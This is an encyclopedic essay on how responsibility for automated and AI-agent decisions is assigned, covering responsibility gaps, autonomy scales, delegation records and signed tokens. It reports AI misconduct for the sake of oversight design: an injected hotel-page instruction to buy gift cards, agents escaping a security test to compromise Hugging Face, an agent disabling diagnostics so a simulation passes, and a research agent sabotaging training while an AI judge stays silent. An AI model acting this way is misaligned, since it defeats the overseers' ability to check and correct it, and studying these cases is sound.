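# Negotiated delegation of control and responsibility: how people are kept answerable for automated decisions

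## Delegation, control and answerability: the ideas

Negotiated delegation of control and responsibility is the process by which people and organisations settle what an automated system may do, who supervises it and who answers when it causes harm. It involves law, engineering and moral philosophy. The process is older than today's artificial intelligence (AI). Hospitals, navies and tax offices handed tasks to computers decades ago, and often worked out who was responsible for the results only after an accident.

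Delegation means giving a person or a system a task and the authority to carry it out within stated limits. For example, a bank might let a program refuse small loans but send large ones to a clerk, so that the size of the loan is one of the limits. The developer builds the system or puts it on the market (European Union law uses the term "provider"). The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work, here the bank. The operator is the person who works with the system or supervises it while it runs. Human oversight means monitoring, approving, correcting or stopping the system, and the clerk, a manager or an outside inspector may do it. Some of the newer systems given tasks this way are AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps with software tools, without an instruction for each step.

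A sociotechnical system consists of the people, organisations, rules and machines that together produce an outcome. A loan refusal, for example, can depend on the bank's lending policy, credit law and the time the clerk has for each file, as well as on the program. Someone who asks why the computer turned her down is therefore usually asking about people too.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

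Responsibility can be forward-looking, meaning a duty to see that something goes well, or backward-looking, meaning that someone is the proper target of praise or blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) retells a case from the computer ethicist Don Gotterbarn in which a programmer neglected the forward-looking duty. The programmer wrote code to raise and lower an X-ray device on a pole but never considered that a patient might be in the way. A technician later set the device to tabletop height, not realising that a patient was still underneath, and it crushed the patient to death. Gotterbarn holds that the programmer had a moral duty to think about such contingencies whether or not the law required it. He also thinks that a profession that understands responsibility only as blame after the event will get good at making excuses.

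Accountability, or answerability, is an actor's obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, meaning a person or body that can question and judge that conduct, after which the actor may face consequences. The political scientist Mark Bovens set out this definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a way to check whether the European Union's institutions were accountable. A forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist, and it need not have given the actor the job. The consequences range from a fine to a ruined reputation, and a different body may impose them. Ombudsmen in many countries, for example, cannot formally punish anyone, yet they often secure redress.

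For Bovens, accountability requires the possibility of consequences, because without it the actor is only handing over information. For a similar reason, he does not count transparency as accountability. A company that publishes documentation for its software gives a possible forum information it could use, but nobody has to examine it, and the company does not have to answer anyone who does.

Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, apply this scheme to machine learning, which builds systems from examples rather than written rules. They take four questions from Bovens: who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. In their account, people who did not directly cause the harm can be accountable without being to blame, because they have the money, the position or the ability to explain. Examples are the corporate officer who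 heads the organisation and the official who bought the system.

Liability is the legal duty to pay or be punished for harm. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whose 1990s essays shaped much of this field, separated it from accountability because people looking for the liable party tend to stop once they find someone, and let the others off. Accountability applies to everyone who contributed to the harm. An insurer may settle the liability by compensating an injured patient in full, even though no one has explained why the machine failed.

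### When blame is fair, and how computers make it harder

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophical accounts of blame share three conditions. The person must have helped cause the outcome, must have known or been able to know that harm might follow, and must have been free to act otherwise.

The standard example in computing is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner analysed the accidents and found software errors, inadequate testing, exaggerated claims about reliability, a badly designed interface, overconfidence in the software and poor follow-up of accident reports. Many people contributed to the deaths, but Leveson and Turner concluded that it was hard to blame any one of them, since any one of these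 failings might not have been fatal without the others.

Knowledge was also lacking. One of the machine's operators testified that it gave many cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety, and that she had become used to them. She tended to ignore them, so she did not notice when the machine was about to overdose a patient. She was in a position to stop the treatment, but her experience with the machine had led her to believe that nothing was wrong.

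The opposite failing is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much and follow its advice without checking it adequately. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Two nearby warships had identified the plane correctly, but their captains did not dispute the cruiser's identification because they thought its automated Aegis defence system gave its crew information they lacked.

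The Therac-25 is a weaker illustration of freedom to act. Nobody coerced the operator, though she could choose only among the actions the designers had built into the controls. Public administration offers clearer cases. In several countries computers largely decide on student loans, benefits, speeding fines and tax returns, and the official who deals with the citizen has little power to change the result. Bovens, in earlier work with Stavros Zouridis, described this as a move of responsibility from "street-level" bureaucrats to "system-level" ones, the managers and computer experts who turn the law into decision trees. These managers and experts now have the discretion that the official at the counter has lost.

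### Matthias's responsibility gap

In these cases control has spread out or moved elsewhere, but people still hold it. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that part of this control disappears when machines can learn.

1. Society can justly hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives.
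2. With an ordinary machine, someone has that control. The manufacturer specifies how the machine will behave. An operator who uses it as specified accepts responsibility for the consequences, and the manufacturer answers for any departure from the specification.
3. A machine that learns while it operates changes the rules by which it acts, so neither manufacturer nor operator can predict what it will do.
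4. In a growing number of situations nobody can supervise it either, because the machine has information the supervisor lacks, because it works too fast, or because supervision would cost too much.
5. Society will not give such machines up, since simpler ones cannot do the work.

There is therefore a growing class of harms for which no person had enough control or knowledge to be fairly blamed. Each such harm is a responsibility gap.

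Matthias gives the example of a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. If it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, the missed meeting could cost a great deal of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the optimum, but the proof does not predict what the lift will do on a given afternoon. The system also learns by trial and error, so its maker has to permit errors. Matthias sees this as a late stage in programmers' long loss of control over their programs. A programmer who wrote every line of a conventional program could inspect and correct it. The designer of a neural network, which stores what it has learned as a large set of numerical weights, can only feed it test cases and watch what it does. That difficulty remains even if the network stops learning before it is sold.

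Matthias's premises about learning are strong, but his step from "nobody could predict this error" to "nobody had control" is weak. He half concedes this in a footnote, where he allows that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning of the dangers. The concession matters because a manufacturer that cannot foresee a particular error may still know that its product will make errors of that kind. The same problem affects his example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available. Its designers deliberately made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms as a result. Matthias takes this as proof that the programmer did all that anyone could, but it is also a decision about which patients will bear which mistakes, and a forum can ask the people who made it to defend it.

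Accidents that are nobody's fault are not new either. Matthias himself describes a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio, with a 20-minute delay, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody blames the technician, and society absorbs the cost, as it does with other such accidents through taxes and insurance. He worries that learning machines will make such cases common in places where people get hurt.

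### Many hands and the barriers to accountability

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of saying who answers for an outcome to which many people contributed. It differs from a responsibility gap, in which nobody had enough control, because several people each had some. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in late 2018 and early 2019, investigators pointed to design errors, human errors, organisational culture and lack of training. Many of those involved could have acted differently, so their number excuses none of them, but it does make it harder to find the right person to call before a forum.

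In a 1996 essay, Nissenbaum listed four barriers to accountability, starting with many hands. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, revisit the list and explain what each barrier hides. When many hands contribute to a system, it is harder to tell who caused what. Calling software errors "bugs" presents them as unavoidable, so nobody treats them as faulty action. When people use the computer as a scapegoat, they attribute the decision to a thing that cannot answer for it and lose sight of the people who can. The last barrier is ownership without liability, where owners claim software as their property but use the licence terms to disclaim any responsibility for how well it works.

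Nissenbaum thought that the trouble lay largely in the habits and institutions around computing, and that people could change them. Matthias argues that learning machines must make mistakes because they learn by trial and error. That may be true of the technique, but it gives developers an even better excuse than the bugs on Nissenbaum's list, because they can present an error as part of how the machine is meant to work. Nissenbaum's remedy is a culture of accountability, in which everyone connected with an outcome expects to answer for it and takes more care beforehand. Without such a culture, blame may fall on whoever was nearest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system over which they had little control.

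### Responsibility as the outcome of negotiation

A responsibility practice is an established way in which a group assigns duties and holds people to them. Job descriptions, professional codes and user manuals are part of such practices, as is the informal expectation that an engineer will explain why a bridge collapsed. New technology unsettles these practices. In *Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies* (2013), Merel Noorman argues that whether people are responsible for what a robotic system does, and how far, is the outcome of continuing negotiations among the people involved. They negotiate what the technology should do, what it means, and how to interpret and assign responsibility. Noorman studies the arrival of drones in the US armed forces, but her argument is general.

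"Negotiation" here includes much more than meeting to sign an agreement. A vendor negotiates when it writes in a manual that the user must watch the screen at all times, a hospital when it declines to buy on those terms, and a court when it refuses to enforce them.

The philosopher Deborah Johnson built her answer to Matthias on the same idea. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2014), she argues that responsibility gaps would arise only if people decided both to release machines that no one understands or controls and to accept that no one answers for them. The first decision does not commit anyone to the second. Strict liability already makes people answer for outcomes they could not control, and other writers whom Johnson cites argue that engineers have a professional duty to account for dangerous products. She grants that a gap may still open, but only because people chose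 to do without practices that would have closed it.

Johnson adds that the machines are not inevitable. Funders, regulators, manufacturers, journalists and the public all influence a design in different ways, and she argues that talk of an unavoidable responsibility gap is harmful because it gets people used to the idea. One of her examples was a 2012 US Defense Department publication that favoured robots that support human decisions over robots with more autonomy. That example is dated, now that developers sell AI agents for the work they can do unattended, but her argument still holds because people also decided to sell those agents.

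Johnson's reply to Matthias is stronger on legal responsibility and accountability than on moral blame. Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of his paper. On the legal side, Johnson seems to be right, because a legislature can make the seller pay whether or not the seller could predict the error. She is also right about accountability, because one can demand an explanation from people without first showing that they are to blame. But Matthias's opening premise is that blaming people for what they could not control is unjust, and strict liability does not show otherwise, since it makes people pay without necessarily condemning them. People can be blamed for the earlier decision to build or release the machine, provided that they knew enough about what they were doing.

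### Meaningful human control: tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven made that proviso into a standard in 2018. They took the term "meaningful human control" from the debate over autonomous weapons and gave it a general definition. A system is under such control when it responds to the relevant human reasons (tracking) and when its outcomes lead back to a person who understands the system (tracing). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains tracking with the example of a program that tells wolves from huskies, which can also illustrate tracing.

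Suppose a farmer installs a camera that should sound an alarm when a wolf comes near but not when the neighbour's huskies do. The developer trained its program on pictures of wolves in snow and huskies in towns. The program may have learned to detect snow rather than wolves. If so, it will classify a wolf on bare ground as a husky, and the alarm won't wake the farmer.

Tracking requires that the behaviour of the whole sociotechnical system reflect the reasons of the relevant people and the facts of the situation. The farmer had the alarm to protect the sheep from wolves, but it responded to the weather, so the condition fails. An off switch within the farmer's reach would not change this. The reasons can also be those of a designer or policy maker, so a machine can meet the condition with nobody operating it.

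Tracing requires that at least one person in the chain of design and use know enough about the system, and understand enough of what is at stake, to be fairly held responsible when it goes wrong. Often that person's key decision came before the failure. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare a drunk driver, who may be incapable of responsible action at the time of the crash but who earlier decided to drink. In the farmer's case, the earlier decision was the choice of pictures. If the developer knew that they all showed wolves in snow and sold the alarm for summer pastures anyway, tracing leads to her. Tracing fails if one team collected the pictures, another sold the product, and nobody ever knew both what the pictures showed and where the cameras would hang. The firm can fix this only by reorganising its work so that someone knows both.

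This is useful against Matthias because it treats his responsibility gap as a design flaw rather than as inevitable. It also sets a demanding test for human oversight, since a supervisor who approves outputs without understanding them cannot satisfy the tracing condition. However, the conditions do not specify how much knowledge is "sufficient", which must differ for a farmer, a radiographer and a general. Even people who know enough may not take care. Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci later described an "active responsibility gap", in which people are not aware, capable or motivated enough to act on their duties.

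### Are the bargains fair?

One objection to the negotiation view is that it describes how people reach an arrangement but gives no way to judge whether the arrangement is fair. The strongest party will usually get its way. Johnson comes close to admitting this at the end of her paper, where she says that if people come to accept robots that nobody understands, it will be because certain actors pushed for it, persuaded others and "won the day". She does not say whether they ought to have won. With a software licence, for example, the company disclaims responsibility and the customer clicks to accept terms they had no chance to change. The patients treated with the Therac-25 had no say in whatever its manufacturer and the hospitals had agreed. If responsibility is simply whatever such dealings settle, then the disclaimer relieves the company of it, and a customer who says the company ought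 to answer is factually mistaken.

Noorman applies the thesis both to whether people are responsible and to whether others will consider them responsible. The first claim is stronger, and it looks false as an account of moral blame, for the reason just given. The second, about what people will accept and enforce, is plausible. Critics can also use it to show that an arrangement powerful parties present as a technical necessity is something they obtained and others can renegotiate.

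The standards for judging the result then have to come from elsewhere. Cooper and colleagues argue that people whose faulty actions contributed to harm are candidates for the role of accountable actor, and that those who suffered the harm, or their representatives, deserve a place in the forum. The licence fails that test because it excuses the software's owner from being an accountable actor and keeps the injured customer out of the forum. Matthias used the control condition to argue that nobody was to blame, but it works equally well to protect the weak. Under that condition, an agreement that blames an operator for an overdose when her screen was full of meaningless messages is unfair, even if she signed it. Bovens proposes judging accountability arrangements from democratic, constitutional and learning perspectives, and warns that each may reveal a different deficit.

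Organisations can also write such standards into their rules before anything goes wrong. *Responsibility and Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2025) distinguishes everyday praise and blame from accountability frameworks, which are rule-governed systems that an institution uses to reward or sanction conduct. It argues that frameworks can bring moral benefits that ordinary blame cannot. One likely benefit is that an injured person can point to a written duty to explain instead of having to win an argument about moral fault against a company with better lawyers.

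That is probably the best reply available, but accepting it means we can't work out from negotiation alone who ought to answer. It also leaves the problem of power partly unsolved, because the strong party can bargain over the standards and over who sits in the forum. The Therac-25's patients deserved a place in the forum on any of these accounts, but someone with the authority to summon the manufacturer still had to give them one.

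## Setting the limits of what a system may do

The bank in the earlier example limited its program by the size of the loan. Engineers have more often described a system's authority by how much it does before a person has to act, using numbered scales. These scales are simple to use, but they leave out most of what a bank would want to specify.

### Scales of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. They introduced a ten-level scale, still cited by engineers, for how decisions are divided between a person and a computer. At level 1 the person makes every decision. Over the next few levels the computer lists the options and then recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its choice if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the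 person stops it in time. At level 7 it acts first and always tells the person afterwards. At level 8 it tells them only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 the computer also decides whether to do the job at all.

If the person is distracted, the machine does nothing at level 5 but acts at level 6. An organisation that moves from level 5 to level 6 to save time gives the machine a good deal of authority, even though the change looks small and the same person sits at the same screen.

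A single number also doesn't show which part of the work the machine does. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens later applied the scale separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A warship's computer may do nearly all of the gathering and analysing while the captain decides whether to fire, but he still depends on the computer for most of what he knows. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) similarly divides authority into four kinds and derives its five levels from them.

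*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the role of the user. It illustrates all five with the same model, the same tools and the same request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

1. As an operator, the user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request.
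2. As a collaborator, the user edits a shared plan, divides the work with the agent and can take over the agent's part at any time.
3. As a consultant, the user comments on work that the agent leads. She can pause it and ask for changes, but she may have no way to take over.
4. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it gets stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential.
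5. As an observer, the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch, and nothing else.

Since the same agent can work at all five levels, Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision and does not simply follow from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. This supports Johnson's point that people choose how much to hand over. A developer who says that its agent is now good enough to work alone still has to justify letting it do so.

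### What the scales leave out

An agent's level of autonomy does not show how much harm it could do. Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from what they call agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Agency depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that runs unattended all day with only a calculator may do little damage, while one with access to a company's payroll could do a great deal even if it sometimes asks permission. The level also does not specify how much money the agent may spend, when its authority ends or whether anyone can undo its actions.

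The boundaries between levels can mislead too. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that can earn money on its own and another that fails until the user clicks to approve a step. A company's safety test might pass the agent that needs the click, though the two agents pose similar risks in practice. The section on human review covers how often users refuse such requests.

Similar level names can mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales. On one, "AI as a consultant" is level 2, where the system helps only when a person invokes it. On Feng and colleagues' scale, "user as a consultant" is level 3, where the agent leads. Their "user" may also be another AI system, so an agent can be at the approver level with no human approving anything.

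These gaps matter once organisations attach rules to the levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) calls for stricter governance of agents at higher levels. It traces a line from the undersea scale through the levels for driving automation to those of Feng and colleagues. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates", each stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given set of tools in a given environment. A developer who added a tool would have to renew the certificate.

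One proposal for finding an agent's level is to run it on a set of tasks without help, then add help one level at a time until it reaches a chosen success rate. It's not clear that this measures the right thing, because the test could give the same level to an agent that needs help because it is weak and an agent whose developer built it to stop and ask. Someone deciding what to delegate needs to know which kind of agent they have.

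### Intelligent AI Delegation, step by step

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind try to specify much of what the scales omit. Their proposed framework covers people who delegate to AI agents, agents that delegate to other agents, and agents that delegate to people. They report no experiment in which anyone used it.

The delegator first assesses the task. The framework lists eleven characteristics, of which three bear most directly on limits: how bad a failure would be, whether anyone can undo the result and how easily someone can check it. Drafting an email is reversible, for example, but sending it is not. Tomašev and colleagues propose delegating a task only if someone can verify the outcome. If the outcome is too vague or takes too much effort to check, the delegator divides the task until each piece can be checked. The researchers would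 skip these steps for small, predictable jobs, because the precautions would take more effort than the work is worth.

This rule would keep many badly specified tasks away from agents. But checking each part of a task can miss qualities that only the whole has. A holiday with a punctual flight, a clean hotel and a well-reviewed restaurant can pass every check and still be a bad one for someone who wanted to rest.

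The delegator then chooses an agent, possibly from competing bids, and the two sides agree on the agent's role and limits. The agent may have to follow a narrow specification, or it may be allowed to set its own sub-goals and delegate work to others. The agreement also covers how often the agent reports and what data it may see. Tomašev and colleagues want the terms to protect the party doing the work too, with compensation if the delegator cancels and a right to renegotiate when circumstances change. The technical literature rarely gives the subordinate side any bargaining rights, and these protections matter most when an agent delegates to a person.

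The framework gives an agent authority through permissions. These can be standing permissions for routine work. In areas such as health care or critical infrastructure, the agent would receive access only when needed and only for the duration of the task, with a person's approval where appropriate. The framework also includes permissions about permissions, which limit what an agent may pass on to others, since an agent that is competent to do a job may not be competent to judge who else could do it.

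Monitoring can cover only the result, or the steps as well. Monitoring gets harder when agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C, because A may have no contract with C and no view of its work. The proposed solution is for B to monitor C and send A a signed report, so that A needs to check only whether B monitors well. An outside certifier could vouch for B's methods. A would still learn about C's failures from B, which chose C and has reason to play them down.

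When the work is finished, the delegator can inspect it directly, as a programmer does by running tests, or pay an auditor. In some cases the agent can supply a mathematical proof that it ran a specified program on a given input, but the proof does not show that it was the right program to run. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest having several agents judge the result and rewarding those that agree with the majority. However, agents built on the same model may all make the same mistake, a danger the framework lists as "cognitive monoculture".

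Finally, the delegator can take back the authority. If an agent's reputation score drops suddenly or a monitoring system flags suspicious behaviour, the framework would automatically cancel the permissions of that agent and every agent further down the chain. Revocation affects only future actions. A payment already sent can be recovered only if the recipient or the bank returns it, so the delegator has to consider at the start whether actions can be reversed.

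### Writing a delegation down

A delegation record holds the terms in a form that a person can read and a computer can check. It must include at least the principal (whoever grants the authority), the agent, the task, the permissions, the spending limit, the expiry and the right to revoke.

Suppose a traveller is going to a conference in Lisbon and will spend at most 800 euros. She asks a booking agent to arrange the trip. It buys a return flight for 310 euros, sets aside 40 euros for trains and passes the hotel booking to a second agent run by another company.

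| Entry | Traveller to booking agent | Booking agent to hotel agent |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The traveller | The booking agent, on the traveller's behalf |
| Agent | The booking agent | The hotel agent |
| Task | Arrange travel and a room for the conference, 10–13 November | Book a room in Lisbon, 10–13 November |
| Permissions | Read the calendar for that week; buy one return flight, train tickets and one hotel stay; hand on the hotel booking | Search for and book one hotel stay |
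| Spending limit | €800 | €450 |
| Expiry | 30 October, 18:00 | 29 October, 18:00 |
| Right to revoke | The traveller, at any time | The traveller or the booking agent, at any time; lapses if the traveller revokes the original record |

The hotel agent's permissions are a subset of the booking agent's, and they expire earlier. The amounts also add up (310 + 40 + 450 = 800). *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a widely used login standard, requires this kind of narrowing. At each step, an agent may pass on no more than it holds.

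Without that rule, the traveller's limits would bind only the booking agent, which could get around them by giving a subcontractor a limit of 2,000 euros. If every delegation narrows the permissions, the last agent has only permissions that the traveller granted, however long the chain is. If any delegation widens them, this is no longer guaranteed for the agents further down the chain.

Narrowing an agent's permissions also limits the damage from attacks. A hotel's web page might include hidden text that instructs visiting agents to buy gift cards. Security engineers call it a "confused deputy" problem when an outsider tricks a program into misusing credentials it legitimately holds. If the hotel agent follows these instructions, the payment service should refuse the purchase, because the record covers only a hotel stay. Even a fraudulent hotel could take no more than 450 euros, and it would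 not get access to the traveller's calendar.

Comparing the links one at a time does not prevent overspending. Suppose the booking agent sends out two hotel agents, each with a limit of 450 euros, and both find a room. Each link passes the test because its limit is below 800 euros, but the trip now costs 1,250 euros. A budget has to be divided among agents, unlike permission to read a calendar, which can be copied to several agents without harm. Some service must therefore keep a running total and reserve each amount as the booking agent hands it on.

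These limits can interrupt the work. If the only decent room costs 470 euros, the hotel agent has to stop and ask for a higher limit. The booking agent can raise the limit to 490 euros by giving up the train tickets, but only the traveller can approve more than that. Tomašev and colleagues propose similar stopping points, called liability firebreaks, where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or halt and ask the human principal for new authority.

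Narrow permissions do not ensure that an agent serves the traveller's purpose, though. The hotel agent could stay within every limit and still book a cheap room an hour from the conference, because nobody told it where the conference was. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from management theory for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without question. They warn that small misunderstandings can pass unchallenged through a chain of such subordinates.

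Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, argues that the errors also compound, since each agent works towards what it estimates the one above will approve. He proposes recording, with every consequential choice, the condition that would have changed it. The booking agent might write that the room must be within walking distance because the first session starts at eight, and that a later start would allow a cheaper area. Anyone can then check the choice against the conference programme. Lumbroso acknowledges that his own examples are self-reported and uncontrolled, so the case for this method rests mostly on the reasoning.

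### What a signature proves

An airline can rely on a delegation record only if it can tell that the traveller issued it. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) address this by building on OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets a calendar service read someone's itinerary from an airline with her permission. They use three tokens, small digital documents that a computer can verify. One identifies the user and another identifies the agent. The user signs the third, a delegation token that refers to the other two. It can hold the limits on the agent's authority, an expiry time and an address for checking whether the user has revoked it.

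Many agents currently log in as the user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) contrasts this impersonation with access "on behalf of" a user, where the token names both the person and the agent. The difference affects who can be held answerable, because if an airline's log shows only a traveller's account, it is evidence that she did whatever the agent did.

Naming the agent can also prevent mistakes. South and colleagues imagine an agent that uses a physician's login to prepare a diagnosis but cannot process a specialist's video assessment. The agent adds a standard warning that it did not use all the information, but the physician overlooks the warning. If the agent's token had listed its limitations, the patient-record system could have flagged the video for a person to review.

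The hotel agent in Lisbon would be harder to cover with current technology. According to *AI Identity* (2026), OAuth 2.0 assumes that a person is present to consent and that authority passes only once, from one program to one service. No widely deployed token format carries a chain of delegations that a service can verify cryptographically.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies signed delegation to money through "mandates", which authorise an agent to spend funds or incur costs for someone. Tomašev and colleagues, whose employer is part of the same company, think that mandates could cap the loss from a failed task and provide an audit trail that the signer cannot plausibly deny. They also note that AP2 does not check the quality of the work, hold the payment until delivery or provide a way to recover the money. A mandate could enforce the traveller's 800-euro limit, but it would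 not keep the agent out of her medical records. South and colleagues' token could do both if the services involved comply with it.

A valid signature proves that someone with the traveller's private key approved this exact text and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't prove that she held the key herself, or that she read and understood the text. South and colleagues propose that a language model translate a user's plain instructions into formal permissions for her to review, but concede that she may miss subtle errors in the translation. Any error she misses will look like her decision because she signed it.

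A signature proves even less about the agent. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, point out that an operator can register a valid identity, build a good reputation and then secretly replace the underlying model with a malicious one without invalidating the signatures. They propose comparing the agent's behaviour while it runs with that of the registered model.

### Developer, deployer and user

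The traveller's record sets only some of the limits on her agent. The developer sets others through training and through filters around the model. The deployer, here a travel company, adds more when it configures the product, and the user gives instructions within what the developer and deployer allow. An action should go ahead only if all of these limits allow it.

Suppose the developer has trained the model never to type card numbers into unfamiliar websites, the travel company permits only airlines with which it has contracts, and the traveller has ruled out night flights. The agent may then buy a daytime flight from a contracted airline through an approved payment page. If the traveller tells it to use any airline, it must still choose a contracted one, because under the narrowing rule she cannot grant a permission that the company has withheld. A deployer may, however, loosen a limit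 that the developer offers only as a default. A firm that tests computer security, for example, may need a model that will write attack code. It is therefore up to developers and deployers to negotiate which limits count as defaults, usually without the user.

The layers also differ in how reliably they limit the system. Training makes some behaviour more likely and some less, and a written instruction works only if the model interprets it as the user meant it. South and colleagues therefore want the basic limits to be formal rules about resources, such as files, databases and websites, which ordinary software can enforce, with plain-language instructions as a supplement. Even if an attacker deceives the model, the model still cannot open a folder that the file system blocks it from opening. This approach seems right for files and money, but it helps less with tasks such as negotiating or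 giving advice, where the harm comes from what the agent writes.

Several layers of limits can also fail at once. In July 2026, AI agents broke out of an OpenAI security test and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, notes that OpenAI had instructed the system to pursue advanced attacks, reduced its tendency to refuse such requests and relied on containment that failed. The test environment was the main limit left, because the instructions and the model's training no longer restrained the system.

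Governments can add limits to those the developer sets, but these work only if someone can apply them. DeBardeleben describes how, in June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it briefly suspended both models for everyone.

### A delegate with nothing to lose

Much of this apparatus comes from human organisations. Tomašev and colleagues draw on management research on how many subordinates one person can supervise, and on the economists' "principal-agent problem", in which someone hires a person whose interests differ from her own. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, objects that AI agents lack a deterrent on which trust in human delegates partly depends. People know that they may lose their jobs or professional standing if they misuse authority, and this affects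 what they do.

DeBardeleben gives the example of an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could make the program finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or switching off the diagnostic that shows something is wrong. A scientist who did this knowingly would be aware that she might face consequences, but the agent has no career to protect. Engineers can retrain it or shut it down afterwards, but DeBardeleben argues that this is engineering feedback and puts no pressure on the agent when it chooses. This would be true even if the agent could predict the damage, because it still would not bear the consequences. He calls the mismatch "accountability asymmetry".

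DeBardeleben allows that it may be possible to build agents that do care about their own future, but thinks this could easily backfire, because an agent that wanted to keep its authority would have a reason to hide its errors and resist being shut down.

The more natural reply is that nobody punishes an autopilot; society holds the people and companies behind it responsible, so sanctions for an agent's conduct must fall on people too. DeBardeleben largely accepts this and says his argument depends on it. He adds that deciding who pays after a failure does not prevent the failure. A company that expects to pay has to put controls in place before the agent acts: narrow permissions, a separate approver for risky changes, logs that nobody can rewrite, and a way to undo mistakes.

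The approver also has to be independent in practice. In one set of simulations that Anthropic ran, a research agent sabotaged a training run it objected to, and the AI judge that reviewed its work did not report the sabotage because the judge shared the objection.

The objection weakens some parts of *Intelligent AI Delegation* more than others. Tomašev and colleagues expect reputation scores and financial deposits to give agents an incentive to behave well. If DeBardeleben is right, these can deter only the agent's owner, and only if the owner has something to lose. A bad score would still help delegators avoid the agent. Spending limits and expiry times don't rely on deterrence, so an 800-euro cap works equally well on an agent that is indifferent to punishment. Companies set similar caps for employees because the threat of punishment doesn't always deter people.

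The framework's statements about accountable agents need more correction. Under Bovens's definition, an accountable actor must be able to face consequences, which an agent in DeBardeleben's sense cannot do. Tomašev and colleagues write that an agent at a firebreak may "assume full, non-transitive liability", but some person or company has to bear that liability. The delegation record therefore needs an eighth entry naming who answers for each agent.

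Without it, the only person in the Lisbon record is the traveller. She signed it and cannot easily deny doing so. The record omits the travel company's settings and the developer's training choices. If the agent books a non-refundable room in the wrong town for 400 euros, the best evidence will show that she authorised the purchase, although she controlled only the wording of the task and the limits she set. Tomašev and colleagues warn against putting people into delegation chains merely to absorb liability, and a signed record that leaves out the companies could put the traveller in that position.

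## Bargaining over the limits: weapons and military AI

Unlike the traveller in the earlier example, who could not bargain with the companies behind her booking agent, armed forces can bargain because they are large customers and write many of their own rules. They still have to reach terms with their own officers and engineers, other states and the companies that supply the software.

### Drones and the people who fly them

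In *Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies*, Noorman illustrates her account of negotiated responsibility with the arrival of drones in the US armed forces. When pilots sat in the cockpit, everyone knew who was allowed to fly, what training the job took and who had to explain a bomb that hit the wrong house. When drones moved the pilot to a ground station thousands of kilometres away, the services had to settle these questions again.

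The Air Force long required trained officer pilots to fly its large drones, while the Army trained enlisted soldiers to operate a similar aircraft that takes off and lands automatically. Flying a drone was a pilot's command in the Air Force and closer to a technician's job in the Army. This supports Noorman's view, since the technology alone did not determine who should hold the responsibility.

Elish (2018), in *24/7*, studied the people around US Air Force drones through fourteen months of fieldwork between 2010 and 2015, at six places in the United States, with officers, retired military personnel, contractors and researchers. She writes about "drone operations" rather than drones because an unmanned aircraft depends on many people to operate, maintain and authorise it. One crew near the battlefield launches and lands the aircraft, while another in the United States flies the mission by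 satellite. Elish argues that this way of distributing action and control was neither obvious nor necessary, and that it took hold because of post-war theories of command, global data networks and a reliance on legal frameworks that justified the violence. In her view, automation hides how people's work has changed more than it removes people from the work.

Elish also found a dispute about what kind of job drone crews have. Officers described it as honourable professional service, but it increasingly resembled civilian employment, with talk of pay, flexibility and job security. The dispute probably affects accountability too. It makes sense to ask crews to justify a strike if they are professionals who exercise judgement, but if they are shift workers who follow procedures, more of the questions should go to whoever wrote the procedures.

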